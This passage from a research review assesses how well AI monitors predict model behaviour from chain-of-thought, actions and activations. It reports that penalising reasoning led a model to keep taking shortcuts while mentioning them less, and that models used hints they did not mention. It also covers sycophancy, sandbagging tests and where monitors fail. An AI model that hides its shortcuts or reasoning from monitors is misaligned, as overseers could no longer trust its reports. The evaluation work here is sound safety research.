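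Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says this was a small run and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words about shortcuts appeared. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and their number also grew by 26%, it would have taken 11 silently at the start and 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting the words would therefore suggest an improvement even though shortcuts had become more common. A monitor that caught exactly the shortcuts the model mentioned would have found 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end.

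In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty, rather than something else about training, made words about shortcuts rarer. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

However, hiding the reasoning from the reward may not always be enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reinforcement learning on outcomes made a model rely more on hints that earned it reward, but according to Young, the model mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

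Counterfactual Simulation Training also optimizes the written reasoning, but it rewards the model for disclosing what its answers depend on. Hase and Potts did not combine it with training for correct answers, so their results don't show whether a model would keep disclosing a shortcut if it could earn more reward by hiding it.

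## Whether seeing more of the model improves prediction

A monitor that reads only a model's chain of thought will miss influences and shortcuts that don't appear there. Access to the model's actions or activations might reveal them. To test this, we need predictors that receive different information but are otherwise similar.

### Reasoning, actions or both

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors with three views of the target model: only its chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or all of its messages. The study uses 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three groups:

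- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests measure something about the output directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

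In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the intervention tests. If the output is a single letter, a monitor that sees only the output can't tell whether the model took "B" from a hint or worked it out itself.

Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its behavior was easier to predict, though it needed more computation. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped more when it could see the target's chain of thought. OpenAI then asked the target model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. Reading only its replies helped monitors less than reading the reasoning behind them.

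A monitor can fail because the view lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret the view. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an incomplete view can still be enough. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

### Scoring a monitor when the cause is uncertain

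OpenAI's metric is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate (the square of the g-mean), so a monitor that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need a correction because the model sometimes gives the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it answers B in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. Then

share of B answers due to the hint = (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75.

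Nobody can tell which runs make up this 75%, so the monitor gets full credit if it flags at least 75% of the B answers. If it flags 60%, its corrected true-positive rate is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If it also clears 90% of the negative cases, its squared g-mean is 0.72. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a similar correction.

This is too generous when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 33%, it accounts for one in eleven B answers. A monitor that flags one case in eleven at random gets full credit for true positives and correctly leaves 91% of the negatives unflagged, so it scores 0.91.

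Random variation makes this worse. If a hint has no effect, about half of the questions will show a positive difference by chance, and the original method kept them all. Guan and colleagues now run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. They use 60% of the runs to check that the effect is clearly above zero and the rest to compute the score. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the earlier method had shown monitoring getting worse late in a training run. With the new method, too few questions passed the check at that stage for a score to be reported, and the decline turned out to be mostly noise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same two-stage method to a newer model.

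Critics who reran parts of the suite found that filtering leaves few usable questions. For three small reasoning models, the hint had a clear enough effect on only 16–24% of questions from AIME and GPQA, and on 3–5% from MATH. The questions that qualify also vary by model, so two models may be scored on largely different sets of questions.

The critics found mislabeled cases in the outcome tests as well. Some coding tasks set a supposedly impossible length limit by dividing a reference solution's length by a random number, and treat any passing program as cheating. In one task the reference had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program with 93. A monitor that correctly found no cheating there would lose credit. When the critics counted only clear cases of cheating, the g-mean on the two length-limit tests rose by about 17 points. Process tests have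 a similar weakness, because a valid solution that the experts didn't list looks like a failure of the monitor.

These problems make the exact scores less reliable, but they don't obviously explain why monitors did so much better with the chain of thought than without it. But the chain of thought doesn't always help enough. OpenAI's models scored very low on a test of whether they had changed a moral judgment to agree with the user. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes monitoring failures even when a model needs its reasoning to reach the answer.

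### Nine prediction tasks

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues extended the comparison to activations. They built nine tasks, most of them about Qwen3-32B, and compared GPT-5.2 monitors with classifiers trained for each task. Three classifiers were probes: a linear probe, an attention probe, and a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features. A fourth used only word frequencies in the chain of thought. The monitors read the chain of thought with or without a few labeled examples, and gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100.

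The table mostly describes results on unfamiliar data, where the training or tuning examples came from different kinds of question than the test examples.

| What the predictor had to judge | Main result |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | All probes above 0.90 AUC; monitors worse than guessing |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B, told again and again that it is wrong, will use a command to delete itself | Linear and sparse-feature probes best by squared g-mean; scoring monitors similar by AUC |
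| Whether the reasoning will make the model report more or less confidence later | All methods near chance |
| Whether the user's opinion changed the model's judgment | Probes and monitors near chance; word-frequency classifier held up best |
| Whether a professor's hint changed the answer | Attention probe 0.67 (squared g-mean); monitor without examples 0.46 |
| Whether the answer is one the model rarely gives | Most methods near chance |
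| Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than usual for the question | Monitors better than most trained classifiers; attention probe about equal |
| How uncertain the model's forced answer is | Every method typically worse than predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences to keep so that the answer stays the same | No method did particularly well |

Trained classifiers beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks. The word-frequency classifier was among the best on average, even though it had no access to activations. So the monitors' failures can't all be due to missing information. In several tasks the text contained useful cues, but a monitor without enough labeled examples couldn't use them. The comparison by Boppana and colleagues has the same imbalance in labeled examples.

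More access didn't guarantee success on new data either. When the test for agreeing with the user moved from moral dilemmas to sarcastic comments, the linear probe fell from 0.81 to about chance, and the best monitor fell from 0.83 to about chance. Some of this drop came from cutoffs between "yes" and "no" that didn't suit the new data.

### Predicting when reasoning will stop

The stopping task has the largest gap between probes and monitors. Qwen3-32B often reaches an answer and then checks it repeatedly. In one example it checked a correct answer 13 times without changing it. The predictor sees the reasoning up to just before the model states an answer, and has to judge whether the model is about to finish or will keep going.

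One continuation would be a poor label. Suppose the model stops soon in 60% of continuations from a given point. A predictor that knows this and says "yes" will look wrong 40% of the time, because the label depends on which continuation the experimenter happened to sample. Ivanova and colleagues therefore generated 50 continuations from each point in the test set:

- If at least 45 stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, the label was "yes".
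- If at least 45 continued for more than 200 tokens, the label was "no".
- They discarded all other points.

Someone else could repeat the procedure and get nearly the same labels. But the discarded points are the ones where the model's behavior is hard to predict, so the probes' high AUC applies only to fairly clear cases. The training sets used labels that took less compute to produce, based on how far a point was from the end of a single run.

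Half of the test cases were positive, but the yes-or-no monitor answered "yes" to 97% of all cases without examples and to every case with examples. A monitor that answers "no" to only 3% of cases can correctly reject at most 6% of the negatives, so its squared g-mean can't exceed 0.06. Monitors that gave scores had the same tendency. A better cutoff alone would not have closed the gap, because AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff and theirs was only 0.60–0.62 on familiar data. A stronger monitor or a better prompt might have closed it, and Ivanova and colleagues don't rule this out.

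Longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so a predictor could do well in this task by counting tokens. Ivanova and colleagues balanced positive and negative test cases within each 500-token range of length and for each question, so that neither length nor the question would predict the answer.

Another confound, which they call text inversion, occurs when an experimenter hides the beginning of the reasoning and asks about it. Later activations contain information about the earlier tokens, so a probe may recover the hidden text, while a monitor that gets only the later text can't. The probe would then predict better even if the activations held no information beyond what the full text provides.

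Other shortcuts depended on the task. When a professor's hint could be wrong, monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often because they could check whether the model's answer was correct. Ivanova and colleagues then made every hint correct. In the task about agreeing with the user, a classifier that used only the uncertainty of forced answers reached 0.83 on unfamiliar data, about as good as the best methods. A probe that does well on this task may be detecting uncertainty without distinguishing it from a tendency to agree with the user.

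### Predicting unsafe responses

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared how well text and activations from a model's reasoning about a harmful request predict whether the model will refuse or comply. The reasoning text can suggest the wrong answer. In one case, s1.1, an open reasoning model, wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave harmful instructions.

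They trained a linear probe on activations from the last token of sentences in the model's reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on three sets of harmful requests. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the predictor found, and a perfect score is 100.

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
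|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the training set's refusal rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students on a smaller test of 60 cases. GPT-4.1's prompt included the same 100 labeled examples used to train the probe. The students who studied these examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

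Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict the response more reliably than text does. The evidence is good for s1.1 but weaker for other models. On StrongReject, the activation probe had the best F1 for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But on a measure that covers all possible cutoffs, a text classifier scored higher than the probe for both models (53.2 vs. 52.7 and 61.1 vs. 54.2).

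This comparison is fairer than most because ModernBERT, like the probe, was trained on labeled examples. But ModernBERT is much smaller than s1.1, and the probe gets activations from a large model that has already processed the text. Training the same probe on another large model's activations as it processes the reasoning would show whether the advantage comes from the target model's own activations or from having a more capable model process the text.

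The probe could also predict the response before the reasoning ended. Its F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end. The starting score is close to what the text monitors achieved with the full reasoning, so the request itself may provide much of the signal. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may show only correlation, so the probe may not be detecting what makes the model refuse.

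### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from activations on a different kind of prediction. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function came from this system, which works in four steps:

1. The target model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
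2. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior.
3. The same model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the explanation.

From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a given edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each one is about an edit that the investigating model selected for testing.

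A predictor then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the claim and the transcript, meaning the prompt and the response. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token.
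- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features at a token, with a short description of each.

The tools could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| View | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
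| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved prediction over the transcript alone, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Different prompts, more tool calls and a second target model did not change the result. An AUC of 0.81 with a tool would have looked like a success without the transcript-only baseline.

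The tools did influence the predictions. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. The predictor therefore lowered its estimated probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the correct direction.

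In another case, the tool misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel, so it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect, but the change eliminated the behavior.

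Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the tools' outputs, which almost always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior but rarely any causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. The missing links also pushed predictors toward answering "no effect". With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

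A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what information affected its output either. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. It chose the show only four times when the show was moved to the bottom.

The negative result has several limits. All three tools read activations, so methods that study the model's weights or circuits might do better. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edit. Most of the behaviors were simple and had causes that an edit to the prompt could isolate. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find habits that others had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such habits produce activations about something that isn't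 in the prompt.

Developers also use these tools for other questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools can still be valuable for such questions, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They also point out that most published case studies don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

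### Labels and the kind of question

These studies are compatible because their predictors had different kinds of help. A probe for unsafe responses learns from labeled examples which activation patterns matter. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had no training on the claims. They turned activations into general descriptions, often thousands of tokens long, and the predictor had to decide which parts were relevant. A trained probe could therefore use information that would not help a predictor reading these descriptions.

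The questions also differed. Some were about whether a model would stop reasoning or refuse a request, which depends partly on its activations in the current run. Others were about how the model would respond to an edited prompt, which starts a new run with different activations that the predictor isn't given.

Suppose the copying model receives *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and outputs 1. A tool that reads its activations might correctly report that both bits are 1. We still couldn't predict whether flipping *b* would change the output, because we wouldn't know which bit the model copies. We would need to know how the model responds to changes, either from experiments or from how its components are connected.

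No study has yet tested both explanations together. A useful experiment would train a probe and a text classifier on the same CHIVE claims and give both the description of the edit. If the probe did better, that would mean activations help a predictor that has been trained to use them.

### Models trained to predict their own changes

In a related experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained the target models themselves. They showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own earlier responses and trained them on about 37,000 and 40,000 such claims, respectively, each with a yes-or-no answer about whether an edit would change the behavior.

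Both models improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a source they had not trained on. Their AUCs came within 0.03 of the AUC Opus 4.8 reached from the transcript without this training. The training also generalized to planted hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterward, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the answer did change and 9% of cases where it did not, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus.

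The larger model answered "yes" too rarely. On the same test, it identified only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered, with no false alarms. Its AUC was better than these answers suggest, so it had learned to rank the cases but not what threshold to use for a "yes".

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

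The yes-or-no predictions probably improved because of the labeled examples rather than access to the model's own activations, since another model learned to make them equally well from the same claims.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result from training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role, called the observer. On tests of lying, cheating and agreeing with users, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for activation oracles. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing the target model's weights helps.

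But those two models also did much worse than the outside model, which had no such training. They may have learned poorly from the data or been weak monitors before training, so we can't tell from their low scores how much access matters. Training the outside model on the same data would be a fairer test.
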